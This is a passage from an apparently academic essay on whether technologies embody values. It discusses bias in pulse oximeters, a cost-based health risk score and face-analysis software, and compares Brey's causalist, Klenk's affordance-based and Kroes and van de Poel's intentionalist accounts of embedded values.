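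When the trade magazine MM+M asked makers of pulse oximeters about new evidence in 2022, they mostly defended their devices. Nonin said its sensors were accurate whatever the patient's skin colour. Medtronic, whose products include the Nellcor line, said its devices met the standards of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Both companies said about 40 per cent of the people in their tests were people of colour, while the FDA looked for 15 per cent with dark skin.

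These replies could be perfectly sincere, because the usual test is poor at detecting this bias. Nonin cited its accuracy root mean square, or A<sub>RMS</sub>, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the oximeter's reading and the true saturation. It combines systematic and random error:

A<sub>RMS</sub>² = (systematic error)² + (random error)²

A device with a random error of 3 points has an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 3.0 if it has no systematic error, and only about 3.4 if it has a systematic error of 1.5 points. Squaring also discards the direction of the error, so a falsely reassuring reading counts the same as a falsely alarming one. Martin and colleagues found that A<sub>RMS</sub> barely changed with differences in bias that greatly changed the number of missed cases. They add that the current international standard relies on this one measure, allows as few as ten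 test subjects and has no requirement about skin tone. A company could therefore run every required test without detecting the bias.

Companies could less plausibly claim ignorance once people wrote to them. Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, asked firms that made or sold oximeters in California to improve them and disclose their limits. None responded, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and the clinic sued. Medtronic settled and, MedTech Dive reported, agreed to give its Californian hospital customers labels and brochures about flawed readings on darker skin. It has since announced a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that a new Philips sensor has an A<sub>RMS</sub> of 1.6 per cent across diverse skin tones, which is a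 good score, but on the same measure that had hidden the problem.

Regulators also knew about the problem. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing on diverse subjects but did not require it. Sleep Review describes an analysis of the summaries that accompany FDA clearances, in which only 25 per cent of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1 per cent before the recommendation. These figures may understate how many companies tested on diverse subjects, because a company could run a test and leave it out of the summary. The FDA warned the public in February 2021 and held expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which recommends at least 150 test subjects with a range of skin tones.

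The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and it will not be binding even when it is final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year. Martin and colleagues also think the draft may be too lenient, because it would tolerate a gap of 1.5 points between light and dark skin, the largest average gap they found in their five models.

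Errors in oximeter readings also affect whatever relies on them. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to grade sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly falters at night. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that, of the breathing events registered by airflow sensors, scoring by oxygen level detected roughly 20 per cent fewer in Black participants than in White ones. Clinics could have foreseen this, because the oximeter's bias had long been documented in print.

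The bias was therefore discoverable at first, and at some point at least some of those responsible came to foresee and accept it. This probably happened at different times for different companies. A firm whose own product appeared in the 2005 experiment had less excuse than a shop that resold imported clips.

### A risk score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. Places are limited, so many use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The records included each patient's risk score and later health.

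At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified for the program automatically, and at that cut-off Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fair version by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

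The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost the following year, and it did that about equally well for Black and White patients. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care and so receive less of it.

Accurate predictions can still be unfair, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose treating each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, who gets fewer appointments. The software predicts every patient's costs exactly, and a care program admits anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. A White patient is then admitted with three chronic conditions, while a Black patient needs four.

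| Chronic conditions | White patient's predicted and actual cost | Admitted? | Black patient's predicted and actual cost | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | Yes | $4,500 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | Yes |

Of two patients with three conditions each, the White patient gets in and the Black patient does not. At a score of exactly $6,000, a White patient has three conditions and a Black patient has four, which is the pattern in the real data. Better predictions would not help, because the predictions are already perfect. The fault is the decision to predict cost when the purpose was to find people who needed care.

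There is an innocent explanation for choosing cost: insurers keep good records of what they pay, "need" is hard to define, and sick people do tend to cost more. The choice is therefore weak evidence that anyone wished to disadvantage Black patients or that nobody foresaw the bias. A health economist who knew that access to care was unequal could have predicted the direction of the bias without seeing any output, and somebody at the company may have done so.

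Checking for the bias requires only patients' scores, diagnoses and race, so anyone with the company's data could have done it. But the obvious test was whether the software predicted costs accurately, and it did for both Black and White patients. As with oximeters, a developer could carefully test the product against its official target and still miss the bias.

The company responded better than most oximeter makers did. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it about their findings, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients in its own national data and confirmed the result. It then worked with them on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent. This cooperation strongly suggests that the company was not committed to the bias in 2019,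 but the people who chose cost as the target had done so earlier.

### Face analysis in 2017

The third case, now mostly of historical interest, is software that several companies sold around 2017 to guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, suspected that the photographs researchers used to test such software were unrepresentative. They sorted the faces in two standard test collections by skin type and found that 79.6 per cent of the people in one, and 86.2 per cent in the other, had lighter skin.

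Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled a more balanced collection of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentary portraits are public, and the sitters usually face the camera. They ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ and compared the error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7 per cent. No product had an error rate above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

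An unbalanced test collection can hide a gap like this. A product might misclassify 1 per cent of lighter-skinned faces and 20 per cent of darker-skinned faces. On a collection in which 86.2 per cent of the faces are lighter-skinned, its overall error rate would be 0.862 × 1 + 0.138 × 20, or about 3.6 per cent, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of more than 96 per cent.

This explains why developers might have overlooked the gap, but not what caused it. The usual explanation is training data with the same imbalance as the test collections. That is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products from outside and could not inspect the companies' training data. Lighting and camera settings could also have contributed. The decision behind the bias is therefore less certain here than in the other two cases, where researchers could trace the error to a calibration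 curve or to the choice of cost as a target.

Two researchers found the bias using 1,270 public photographs, and each company could have done the same before selling its product. The error rates cannot show whether any company did so and kept quiet. They also do not describe current products, since the companies have had nine years to retrain or replace the ones tested.

### Inferring intent from outcomes

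If a company had chosen the oximeter's calibration curve because it would fail on dark skin, its oximeters would give the same readings as the real ones, and Martin and colleagues would have collected the same 11,018 pairs of measurements. Outcome studies can establish that a difference is stable, how large it is and whom it affects. Researchers who can also see inside the system can often identify the decision that caused the difference, but they cannot recover what the people who made that decision were thinking.

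Learning what a company knew or intended takes a different kind of evidence, such as internal emails or the testimony that American Airlines' president gave to Congress about its reservation system. Even then, people within a company may know different things. An engineer may have noticed the problem and told a manager who forgot about it. A company's behaviour after a warning is informative but ambiguous. The oximeter companies that did not respond to the clinic's letter may have been indifferent, their lawyers may have told them to keep quiet, or the letter may not have reached the right person.

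These gaps in the record trouble an intentionalist much more than a causalist, and courts also treat intended and unintended discrimination differently.

None of the three cases is a good example of an unforeseeable bias. This may have more to do with research than with technology, because researchers can only measure a harm that somebody has thought to look for, and the makers could usually have looked for it too.

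## How does the causalist account explain embedded values?

On the causalist account, whether unfairness is embedded in the pulse oximeter depends only on what the device tends to do in ordinary use, so a causalist can decide the question without evidence of what its makers intended. A defender of the neutrality thesis would object that a device has no effects until somebody uses it, and that people use the same device in very different ways. Brey therefore has to show that some effects still belong to the artefact, and he starts with an example that seems to contradict this claim.

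### The hammer and the car

A hammer can drive nails, break things, kill someone, flatten dough, hold down a pile of papers or conduct electricity. These uses have no obvious effect in common, so all the consequences seem to come from the uses rather than from the hammer itself.

Brey replies that this argument relies on too strict a standard, on which a consequence belongs to an artefact only if it follows from every possible use. A consequence might recur across a wide range of uses without occurring in all of them. If even a few artefacts have such consequences, it is false that an artefact's consequences always differ from one use to the next.

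His example is the petrol car. People commute in cars, drive them for pleasure, carry paying passengers, race them and even use them for contract killings. All of these uses burn petrol, release greenhouse gases and other pollutants, make noise and move at least one person at high speed. The exceptions he lists are cars used as museum pieces, shelter from the rain or barricades.

Brey gives the exceptions less weight on the grounds that they depend on the other uses. Protesters can build a barricade out of cars only because factories make cars, and factories make them because people want to drive. Commuting is therefore a central use of cars, and blocking a street is a peripheral one. Brey counts a consequence as built in if it occurs in all of the central uses.

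In *Understanding Engineering Design and Its Social, Political, and Moral Dimensions*, Brey (2022) compares petrol cars with electric ones to answer an objection a neutralist could raise, that the pollution still comes from somebody's decision to drive. If two neighbours drive the same route, one in a petrol car and the other in an electric car, only the petrol car emits exhaust fumes. The hammer argument showed that the outcome can vary with how the same artefact is used, and this comparison shows that it can also vary with the artefact when the use stays the same. The outcome therefore depends on both use and design, which is all Brey needs to show, since he never claimed that use was irrelevant.

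The same comparison works for software. If two couples plan identical weddings with different calendar programs, and only one program passes on the guests' phone numbers, the difference must come from the programs.

In *The Strategic Role of Technology in a Good Society*, Brey (2018) treats a product's built-in consequences as strong tendencies. A petrol car normally releases greenhouse gases when people use it, unless the setting is highly unusual or somebody takes extraordinary steps to prevent it. For example, its owner could attach a device that captures the gases and turns them into bio-oil. Brey calls this a "weak, contextual determinism". He rejects the technological determinism that talk of built-in consequences can suggest, which he describes as the view that products reliably cause certain social consequences regardless of context or use.

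What counts as an extraordinary step can change. If manufacturers fitted the device to every new car, new cars would no longer tend to release greenhouse gases. In software, the default settings often determine whether avoiding a harm takes an extraordinary step. A calendar that leaks contacts unless the user finds a switch four menus down still tends to harm privacy, since few people will find it. If the program clearly asked every new user for permission and sent nothing without it, refusing would take no special effort, and it would be much harder to call the leak a tendency of the program.

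### Why some artefacts are less neutral than others

Brey grants that the neutrality view works for simple, versatile tools like hammers. It works badly for a microwave oven, which has few uses besides heating food. For artefacts between these extremes, he thinks the extent of their built-in consequences varies with two factors.

Artefacts differ in how far they act on their own. An engine burns fuel and a robot may carry out a complicated task, whereas a hand tool does little until someone picks it up. Buildings, bridges and canals are a special case because they constrain where people can go just by being there, without acting.

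The other factor is how fixed the artefact's context of use is. A machine's effects are easier to predict if the same sorts of people always use it for the same purpose in the same kind of place.

Computer systems vary widely in how much they do without further human choices and in how similar their users and uses are. A laptop is much like a hammer, as Brey remarks in passing, because its effects depend so heavily on what its owner does with it. The program that matches medical graduates with hospitals is at the other extreme. Once everyone has submitted a list, it produces the appointments without further human choices, and it does the same job for the same kinds of people every year. We would expect such a program to have built-in consequences, and one consequence of the old version was that it favoured hospitals. The leaking calendar is high only on the first factor, because it sends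 users' contacts without their help but its users have little in common.

A fixed context can also turn a physical effect into a social one. Brey imagines an overpass 180 centimetres high, which blocks anything taller wherever it stands. Suppose it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and the city's cars are generally lower than 180 centimetres while its buses are taller. The overpass then lets cars through to the island but keeps buses off. If most white residents own cars and black residents mainly travel by bus, it also gives white residents easy access to the island and denies it to black residents.

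The overpass's physical effect becomes a racial one through two reliable correlations, between height and type of vehicle and between type of vehicle and race. The hospital risk score worked similarly, through the correlation between cost and race among equally sick patients. Such correlations can disappear. If the bus company bought lower buses, the overpass would no longer exclude anybody by race, and a causalist would have to say that it had lost a disvalue although nobody had altered it.

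Brey adapted the overpass from Winner's account of Robert Moses's bridges on Long Island. Heyndels (2023) notes in *Technology and Neutrality* that other writers dispute the historical accuracy of that account. Brey's argument doesn't depend on whether Moses used the bridges to keep people out, because Brey's overpass would exclude the same people even if an engineer had chosen its height to save concrete.

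The overpass example also suggests how Brey's definition could cover the badly placed cash machine, which seemed to fall outside it. Brey attributes a consequence to one particular overpass because of where it stands. By the same reasoning, this particular cash machine tends to exclude people nearby, even though its model does not tend to exclude people.

### From consequences to values

To connect consequences to values, Brey has to explain how a physical or social effect can count as promoting or harming something as abstract as privacy. He does this with what he calls satisfaction conditions, the conditions the world would have to meet for a value to be realised. For informational privacy, the condition he proposes is that people control who has access to personal information about them.

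Before a bride installs the leaking calendar, she and her friends have some control over who gets their phone numbers. Afterwards, a company they have never heard of has the numbers too, so there is a little less privacy in the world. Since this happens across all the calendar's central uses, the calendar meets Brey's definition of an embedded disvalue.

This makes an embedded value fairly easy to investigate. One specifies the condition, finds out how people ordinarily use the system, and checks whether those uses bring the world closer to the condition or further from it. However, people may specify the condition differently. A loan program might apply the same income threshold to every applicant and therefore refuse far more people from one group than from another. Someone who thinks fairness requires the same rule for everybody will find no disvalue in the program, but someone who thinks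 it requires roughly equal access to loans will find one. They could agree about every effect of the program and still disagree about what is embedded in it, because the causalist account explains how a value gets embedded but doesn't define fairness.

Brey treats "good for privacy" as a claim of the same kind as "good for health". A messaging program could be good for privacy and bad for public safety, so identifying a value embedded in it does not settle whether it is good for society on balance.

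### Values that artefacts only express

Brey attributes the expressive conception to Johnson and to Flanagan, Howe and colleagues in *Embodying Values in Technology* (2009). On this conception, artefacts carry values as symbols do, and the values are those of the artefact's designers or users.

What an artefact expresses can differ completely from what it tends to cause. Suppose the leaking calendar opens with a picture of a shield and the words "Your privacy matters to us", then sends the user's contacts to a stranger. Privacy is one of its expressed values, but it has harm to privacy as an embedded disvalue in the causalist's sense. Another calendar, with no shield or slogan, might promote privacy by keeping everything on the user's own machine, without expressing anything about it.

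Symbols can have effects. Brey allows that people may adopt the values an artefact expresses, so that expressing a value helps to promote it. A computer game full of racial stereotypes, for example, might make some players more prejudiced. Brey leaves open how often this happens, which is an empirical question. A symbol can also undermine the value it expresses. If the shield reassures users so well that they enter more of their friends' details, it makes the loss of privacy worse. In both cases the causalist account covers the symbol because of its effects, not its meaning.

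### Klenk's affordance account

Michael Klenk has argued that designers' intentions are often impossible to discover, and he defends a second account that doesn't refer to them. He doesn't call himself a causalist. His account is based on affordances, an idea from the psychologist James Gibson's work on perception. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) explains that an affordance depends on both the object and the user. A chair affords sitting because of its shape and stability together with the bodies and customs of the people around it.

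Under Klenk's definition, an artefact *x* embodies a positive value if and only if it affords an ability *A* to a set of subjects *S* in conditions *C* and there is reason to respond positively to *A*. If there is reason to respond negatively to *A*, the artefact embodies a negative value.

One example is a coin-sized tracking tag that people attach to their keys and locate with a phone app. Here *x* is the tag and its app. *S* is everyone who has a phone and could slip a tag into another person's bag. *C* is a city where enough passing phones pick up the tag's signal and report its position. *A* is the ability to follow someone's movements without their knowledge. There is strong reason to oppose people having this ability, so the tag embodies a negative value. It also embodies a positive value, because it gives people the ability to find lost keys, which there is reason to welcome.

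Klenk argues that an artefact can have value because of what it affords, even if it is never used, like a rifle that nobody will ever fire. An affordance depends on the artefact's own features and on its surroundings, but it is still an objective property, because a chair affords sitting even when the room is empty. Making something possible can also be good or bad, whether or not anybody does it. Klenk compares this with a disposition such as truthfulness, which can be good in a person who isn't currently speaking.

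Brey also discusses affordances, but denies that they are objective features of artefacts. His example is the old-fashioned hotel key with a heavy weight attached. The weight discourages guests from taking the key out with them, but it would not if guests typically had servants to carry things. The apparent disagreement with Klenk is mostly verbal. Brey means that the effect does not depend on the key alone, which Klenk accepts. When Klenk calls an affordance objective, he means that it exists whether or not anyone notices or uses it, which Brey need not deny.

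The real difference is between what an artefact makes possible and what it tends to bring about. Klenk says that an affordance makes an outcome more likely provided that somebody is aiming at it. Some invented figures show how much this condition matters. Suppose a company sells a million tracking tags, that one buyer in a thousand tries to follow somebody secretly, and that 90 per cent of those who try succeed. Then

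share of buyers who secretly follow someone = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

or 900 people in a million. For Klenk, the important figure is the 90 per cent, because it measures how well the tag enables those who want to stalk. Brey would look at what happens across the tag's central uses, which are finding keys and luggage. Stalking is a peripheral use, so on his definition the tag has no embedded tendency to harm privacy.

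Brey's verdict is hard to accept, especially given his own comparison of petrol and electric cars. He thought it wrong to attribute car emissions to use alone, because some designs produce them and others don't. A company could likewise build a tag that warns people when a stranger's tag is travelling with them, and attempts at stalking would fail more often with that tag than with one that gives no warning. The same reasoning suggests that the stalking should not be attributed to use alone. Brey could reply that a peripheral effect may depend on design without being an embedded value, and that a company should reduce it anyway. That reply is consistent, but it means that embedded values are only some of the morally important effects of design.

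Brey's account works better than Klenk's when an effect doesn't involve anyone exercising an ability. Drivers are not trying to emit greenhouse gases, and it would be odd to say that their cars give them the ability to do so. An oximeter that misses low oxygen in a dark-skinned patient doesn't obviously give anyone a harmful ability either. Instead, it leaves the nurse less able to tell that the patient is in danger. Klenk could say that the oximeter affords reliable detection to a narrower set of nurse-and-patient pairs than it should. But his definition concerns the abilities that artefacts give people, and much bias consists of giving an ability to some people and not to others. Brey can describe such effects more easily because he pairs affordances with constraints, such as the weight on the hotel key.

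Klenk has since applied the idea of affordances to generative AI. He describes a woman in a café confiding in a chatbot that seems like a patient old friend. In his view, such systems invite people to experience their output as though it came from someone with intentions, even if they know it didn't. Conversational interfaces and apparent memory probably strengthen the effect. He leaves open whether this affordance is valuable. On his account, psychologists can establish which affordances a system has, but deciding how people have reason to respond takes moral argument.

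The chatbot also stretches the notion of an ability. The woman might be able to treat a teapot as a friend if she tried, but the chatbot's fluent and sympathetic replies draw her into treating it as one. When most people respond this way without trying to, the ability is already close to what Brey calls a tendency.

### Bread knives and spoons

An artefact's embedded values can't include every value it could possibly help or harm. Otherwise, a bread knife would embody harm to life because it can kill, and so would a spoon, which a murderer uses to attack his victim for years in a short comic film that Klenk discusses. A list of embedded values would then be useless, because it would not distinguish a spoon from an assault rifle.

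Heyndels raises a related problem about functions. Some philosophers count any contribution that a thing makes to a larger system as one of its functions. On this view, a water bottle that helps its owner stay hydrated also has the function of contributing to her family, her sports club, her employer and the global economy. Everything affects many other things, however slightly, so any account based on effects needs a way to exclude most effects.

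Brey excludes uses such as killing someone with a bread knife by considering only an artifact's central uses. Factories make bread knives for slicing bread, so that is their central use, and it doesn't kill anyone. The same reasoning applies to a spoon. This solution is simple and doesn't require anyone to estimate how dangerous a knife is.

Klenk accepts that spoons afford killing, but he grades affordances by how many people would have the ability, how likely they would be to succeed in normal circumstances if they tried, and how normal those circumstances are. Someone who tried to kill with a spoon would be very unlikely to succeed, so the spoon has little or no negative value.

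The bread knife is a harder case for Klenk. Almost any adult can pick one up, an attacker would have a fair chance of killing someone with it, and a kitchen is a very ordinary setting. A rifle is deadlier, but by these three questions the bread knife still looks like a fairly dangerous weapon. Klenk could accept this and add that the knife's positive value, as a tool for cutting bread, is much greater. He may well be right, but he would still be attributing a negative value to ordinary bread knives, which is not what most people mean when they say that a technology embodies harm.

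The table compares the two accounts on several effects, leaving aside how good or bad each effect is.

| Artefact and effect | Does the effect recur across central uses? | Could a person who wanted the effect easily produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking calendar: outsiders get the user's contacts | Yes | Yes, the company that receives them |
| Petrol car: greenhouse gases | Yes | Yes, but drivers don't want it |
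| Tracking tag: secretly following someone | No | Yes |
| Bread knife: killing | No | Fairly easily |
| Spoon: killing | No | No |

The bread knife and the tracking tag get the same pair of answers, although many people would feel that something is wrong with the tag but not the knife. Perhaps this is because a tag's maker can easily make stalking harder without making the tag much worse at finding keys, whereas a knife that can't cut flesh will also be bad at cutting crusty bread. If so, people object to the tag partly because a better design was available. Neither account's definition mentions alternative designs.

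Tollon tries to improve Klenk's account by grading affordances by their force, which is how strongly an artefact invites or demands an action. An AK-47 and a small handgun both afford killing, but he argues that the AK-47 does so more forcefully. A bread knife presumably affords killing with very little force, since hardly anyone who picks one up feels prompted to kill.

Default settings provide a better argument for this amendment than guns do. A pension scheme that workers must opt into gives them the same choices as one they must opt out of. Yet according to a study that Tollon cites, a switch from opt-in to opt-out schemes in the United Kingdom raised participation among eligible private-sector workers by 37 per cent. Force explains why the results differ even though workers have the same choices. It could also explain how a recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles to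 show a person next, can promote harmful material even though the user is free to choose something else.

One difficulty is that Tollon ranks the AK-47 above the handgun partly because its makers explicitly designed it to be as lethal as possible, while a small handgun might be only for self-defence. This reason depends on the designers' intentions, which a causalist account is supposed to do without. He could appeal to the rifle's range and rate of fire instead.

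The other difficulty arises from Tollon's distinction between affordances that are merely available and those that are meaningful to a particular person. Anyone can use the tracking tag to follow someone, but that possibility may matter more to a jealous former husband than to a commuter who just wants to stop losing his keys. The distinction is good psychology, but if an affordance's strength depends on a person's history and concerns, somebody has to decide whose history and concerns to use in evaluating the tag. The obvious answer is to look at how the tag's users respond on the whole, which again means asking what the tag tends to bring about when ordinary people use it.

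### Which uses are central, and how strong must a tendency be?

Brey describes central uses as accepted, frequent and responsible for the continued production of the artefact. Most central uses have all three features, but a use can have some without the others. For example, people might use a file-sharing program mostly to copy films without paying. This use is frequent, and the program would disappear without it, but the film studios and the courts don't accept it. If acceptance is essential, the program has no embedded tendency to undermine copyright, even though it does so nearly every time someone opens it, and Brey can't want that result.

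His own example points to the same problem. He includes contract killings among the central uses of cars, apparently because hired killers drive to their targets as other people drive to work. But contract killing is neither accepted nor frequent, and car manufacturers don't depend on it. It resembles commuting in that it uses the car's capacity for driving.

Brey later describes a central use as one that is prevalent in society and tends to rely on the product's advanced functional features, which result from complex design. This description fits the example somewhat better. A barricade needs only something large and heavy, so that use doesn't qualify, but the file-sharing program's main use does. Contract killing still doesn't qualify, because it isn't prevalent, but Brey could treat it as a rare instance of driving, which is prevalent.

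Which values count as embedded can therefore depend on how finely one divides the uses. If "driving" is a single use, it has the consequences of all driving. If commuting, racing and fleeing from the police are separate uses, each has its own consequences, and some may be too rare to count. Similarly, stalking is a peripheral use of the tracking tag if one lists it separately, but it is also an instance of the tag's most central use, "finding out where a tag is".

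Nobody has special authority to decide how to sort the uses of a product into kinds. A manufacturer can say what its product is for, but on a causalist account this can't be decisive, because the maker's intentions would then determine the embedded values. Surveys and usage logs can show how often people do something, but not which actions count as the same kind of use. Klenk faces the same problem with "normal circumstances". He doubts that anyone can define normality without value judgements, and suggests that what is normal depends on the practical interests of whoever is asking. For example, a hospital buying oximeters would reasonably count their use on dark-skinned patients as normal, whatever the maker had in mind.

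The strength of a tendency is equally hard to specify. Brey says that built-in consequences normally happen when people use the artefact. The calendar's leak meets this test because it happens every time. The oximeter is a less clear case because, even for the Black patients in the Michigan hospital's records, a reassuring reading did not normally hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

A causalist can avoid this result by treating the upward shift in readings on dark skin as the regular effect, and the missed emergencies as its occasional results. Unfairness can then be embedded in the device because dark-skinned patients regularly face a greater risk, even though most of them are not harmed. This description seems right, since a loaded die is still loaded on the throws when it happens to land fairly. But if small shifts in probability count, a great many artefacts will have embedded disvalues,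 including the old residency match, whose bias towards hospitals changed the result for hardly any applicants.

Brey does not say how large an effect has to be, and a single threshold would probably be a mistake, because a small shift in a device that warns of suffocation matters more than a large shift in one that recommends restaurants. Causalists can say that a disvalue is embedded and report its size separately. Calling a disvalue embedded would then not imply that it is serious, just as a doctor can report a heart murmur without implying that it is dangerous.

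### Systems with opposed tendencies

The internet is a hard case for any account of this kind because it seems to both promote and harm the same value, democracy. In 1997 the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson examined the claim that the internet is an inherently democratic technology. As Brey summarises her analysis, she accepted that it had democratic potential because it is distributed and has no hierarchy, so it gives power to individuals and encourages them to discuss public questions. But she warned that filtering systems could give a small group control over what everyone else sees. She concluded that the internet had both democratic and undemocratic tendencies, and that future use and development would decide which became dominant.

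In *Is the Net Democratic?*, the journalist and lawyer Andrew Shapiro similarly answered yes and no, describing cyberspace as "a collection of competing values and contradictory attributes". He complained that opponents of regulation were especially fond of calling the internet inherently democratising, since a technology that does good by itself would need no rules.

Brey's account allows a system to promote one value and harm another, as the tracking tag could promote convenience and harm privacy. But he defines an embedded value as a tendency that appears in all of an artefact's central uses, and the internet's democratic tendency doesn't. A citizen who publishes evidence of corruption and a government that blocks the page are both using the internet in common ways. If both uses are central, neither the democratic tendency nor the undemocratic one appears in all central uses. Taken strictly,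 Brey's definition implies that the internet has no embedded value or disvalue concerning democracy, even though he describes Johnson as having found tendencies of both kinds in it.

A causalist could avoid this problem by dividing the internet into parts. The rules that let data travel by many routes, without a central switchboard, tend to make control difficult, while the software a government installs to block pages tends to make it easier. Each part has a fairly consistent tendency, so a causalist can ask how strong each tendency is in a given country.

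Johnson (2007), in *Democracy, Technology, and Information Societies*, would probably resist this division. She lists metaphysical, moral, material and associational values that she had connected with the internet in earlier work. But she also argues that the internet includes, besides hardware, software and telecommunications, the companies that build and sell the equipment, bodies such as ICANN that help keep the network working, and the people who have learned to use it. She calls this combination of machines and institutions a sociotechnical system, and she attributes the values to the whole system.

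Treating laws and companies as part of the system makes it easier to explain why the same equipment supports open debate in one country and censorship in another, since the laws and companies differ. It also makes the claim that technology has values much less surprising, because hardly anyone would deny that a system that includes a government has values. Brey's claim is bolder because it concerns the artefact and treats the institutions as its context. Keeping the artefact and the institutions separate is also useful for someone deciding whether to change the software or the law.

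Heyndels doubts that it makes sense to add and subtract the values an artefact embodies, or that conflicting values would always cancel out and leave the artefact neutral even if they could be added. A perfect balance would not make a system neutral in any useful sense anyway. A messaging program that protects dissidents from the secret police may protect blackmailers just as well. If the good and the harm were exactly equal, the program would still have two large effects, and a change to its design might reduce one without reducing the other.

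## How does the intentionalist account explain embedded values?

Causalists find it hard to say which uses of an artefact are central, because on their account nobody has special authority to decide. Intentionalists give that authority to the designers, who determine what the artefact is for and how people should use it. But designers can't build in a value just by wanting it, because the artefact also has to work.

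Kroes and van de Poel proposed the account in their chapter for Kroes and Verbeek's collection. Read as a full definition, and not only as a sufficient condition, it comes to this. An artefact *x* embodies a value *V* if and only if

1. its designers designed *x* for *V*,
2. *x* can serve *V* when people use it properly in suitable circumstances, and
3. *x* can serve *V* because its designers designed it for *V*.

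A sound sea dike embodies safety because it meets all three conditions. Engineers chose its height and materials to keep people safe from floods, it does keep them safe, and it does so because of those choices.

The intentionalist account requires that designers aimed at a value for their artifact to embody it. This rules out the protection of art as a value embodied in hygrometers. A museum may use a hygrometer to protect its paintings, but its makers designed it to measure humidity for any buyer. The requirement also rules out killing as a disvalue embodied in bread knives, and it excludes accidental benefits, such as shoppers' privacy when a till keeps no records because storage is expensive.

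The badly designed pacemaker fails the second condition, so it does not embody the well-being that its designers aimed at. If a surgeon connects a well-designed pacemaker wrongly, the patient is no better off, but the pacemaker still embodies that value because the fault lies in the surgery.

The last condition excludes success by coincidence. Suppose a company designs a messaging program for privacy, but botches the encryption so that anyone could read the messages on its server. Nobody does, because the server deletes each message within seconds to save disk space. The program protects privacy, as its designers intended, but not because of anything they did for that purpose.

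### What "designed for" covers

Kroes and van de Poel set a fairly low minimum for saying that an artefact is "designed for" a value. Somebody must have made an effort to give it the capacity to serve that value. Designers can do more, for instance by optimising the artefact for the value or trying to prevent uses that would destroy it. A single afternoon's work on privacy might meet the minimum, but for the value to be embedded, the program would also have to protect privacy as a result of that work.

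An artefact can embody a value that is not part of its function. A chemical plant's function is to produce chemicals, but it embodies safety if engineers successfully designed it to make accidents unlikely. The same is true of disvalues. The function of Moses's overpasses was to carry one road over another, but on Winner's version of the story, Moses made them low for racist reasons, and Kroes and van de Poel conclude that the overpasses embody racism. If buses had fitted under them after all, people could still condemn Moses's intentions, but not the overpasses.

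### Between hopes and outcomes

Kroes and van de Poel distinguish an artefact's embodied value from its intended value, which is the value its designers meant it to have, and from its realised value, which results from its use. Their argument relies on the point about the vase that someone has promised to hand over: a reason to look after a thing reflects its value only if the reason comes from the thing itself. Philosophers call the difficulty with reasons that come from elsewhere the "wrong kind of reasons" problem.

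Intended values have this problem. Suppose a charity's engineers spend years on a water filter that turns out to let bacteria through. Their dedication is no reason to drink the filtered water, though it is a reason to admire them and perhaps to fund their next project.

The same problem arises for realised values. Suppose a motorcyclist speeding through thick fog hits a speed bump and dies. The bump contributed to the death, but the fog and the speed explain why hitting it was fatal when millions of other encounters with speed bumps were not. One such accident is no reason to think badly of speed bumps. If careful riders kept crashing at the same bump in good weather, that would be evidence that its design doesn't serve safety.

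However, a designer's intentions also seem to be outside the thing itself. They are in the designer's head, and the designer may have died decades ago. If a reason to favour a dike must come from the dike itself, it is not obvious why anyone's intentions should matter.

Kroes and van de Poel reply that what makes something a dike is partly its designers' intention. A natural bank of sand and clay could have the same shape and hold back the same water, but it would not be a dike, because nobody made it for that purpose. On their view, an artefact consists of a physical structure together with a function, and the function depends on what its designers intended. The structure must also be capable of doing the job, so the designers' dedication is not enough in the case of the water filter.

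### The wedding ring

This reply allows an artefact's value to depend partly on its history. Kroes and van de Poel therefore need a kind of value that belongs to a thing without depending only on its physical make-up. They call it "extrinsic final value", a term that combines two distinctions.

A thing has *final* value if it is valuable for its own sake, and *instrumental* value if it is valuable as a means to something else. Its value is *intrinsic* if it depends only on the thing's own properties, so that an exact copy would have the same value in any circumstances, and *extrinsic* if it also depends on the thing's relations to other things or people. The philosopher G. E. Moore assumed that only final values could be intrinsic. In 1983 Christine Korsgaard pointed out that these are two different distinctions, and argued that a thing can be good for its own sake even if its goodness depends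 on something else.

For example, a daughter treasures her mother's wedding ring for its own sake, not because she could sell it. She would not treasure a perfect copy in the same way. The ring's value is final because she cares about the ring itself, and extrinsic because it depends on the ring having belonged to her mother.

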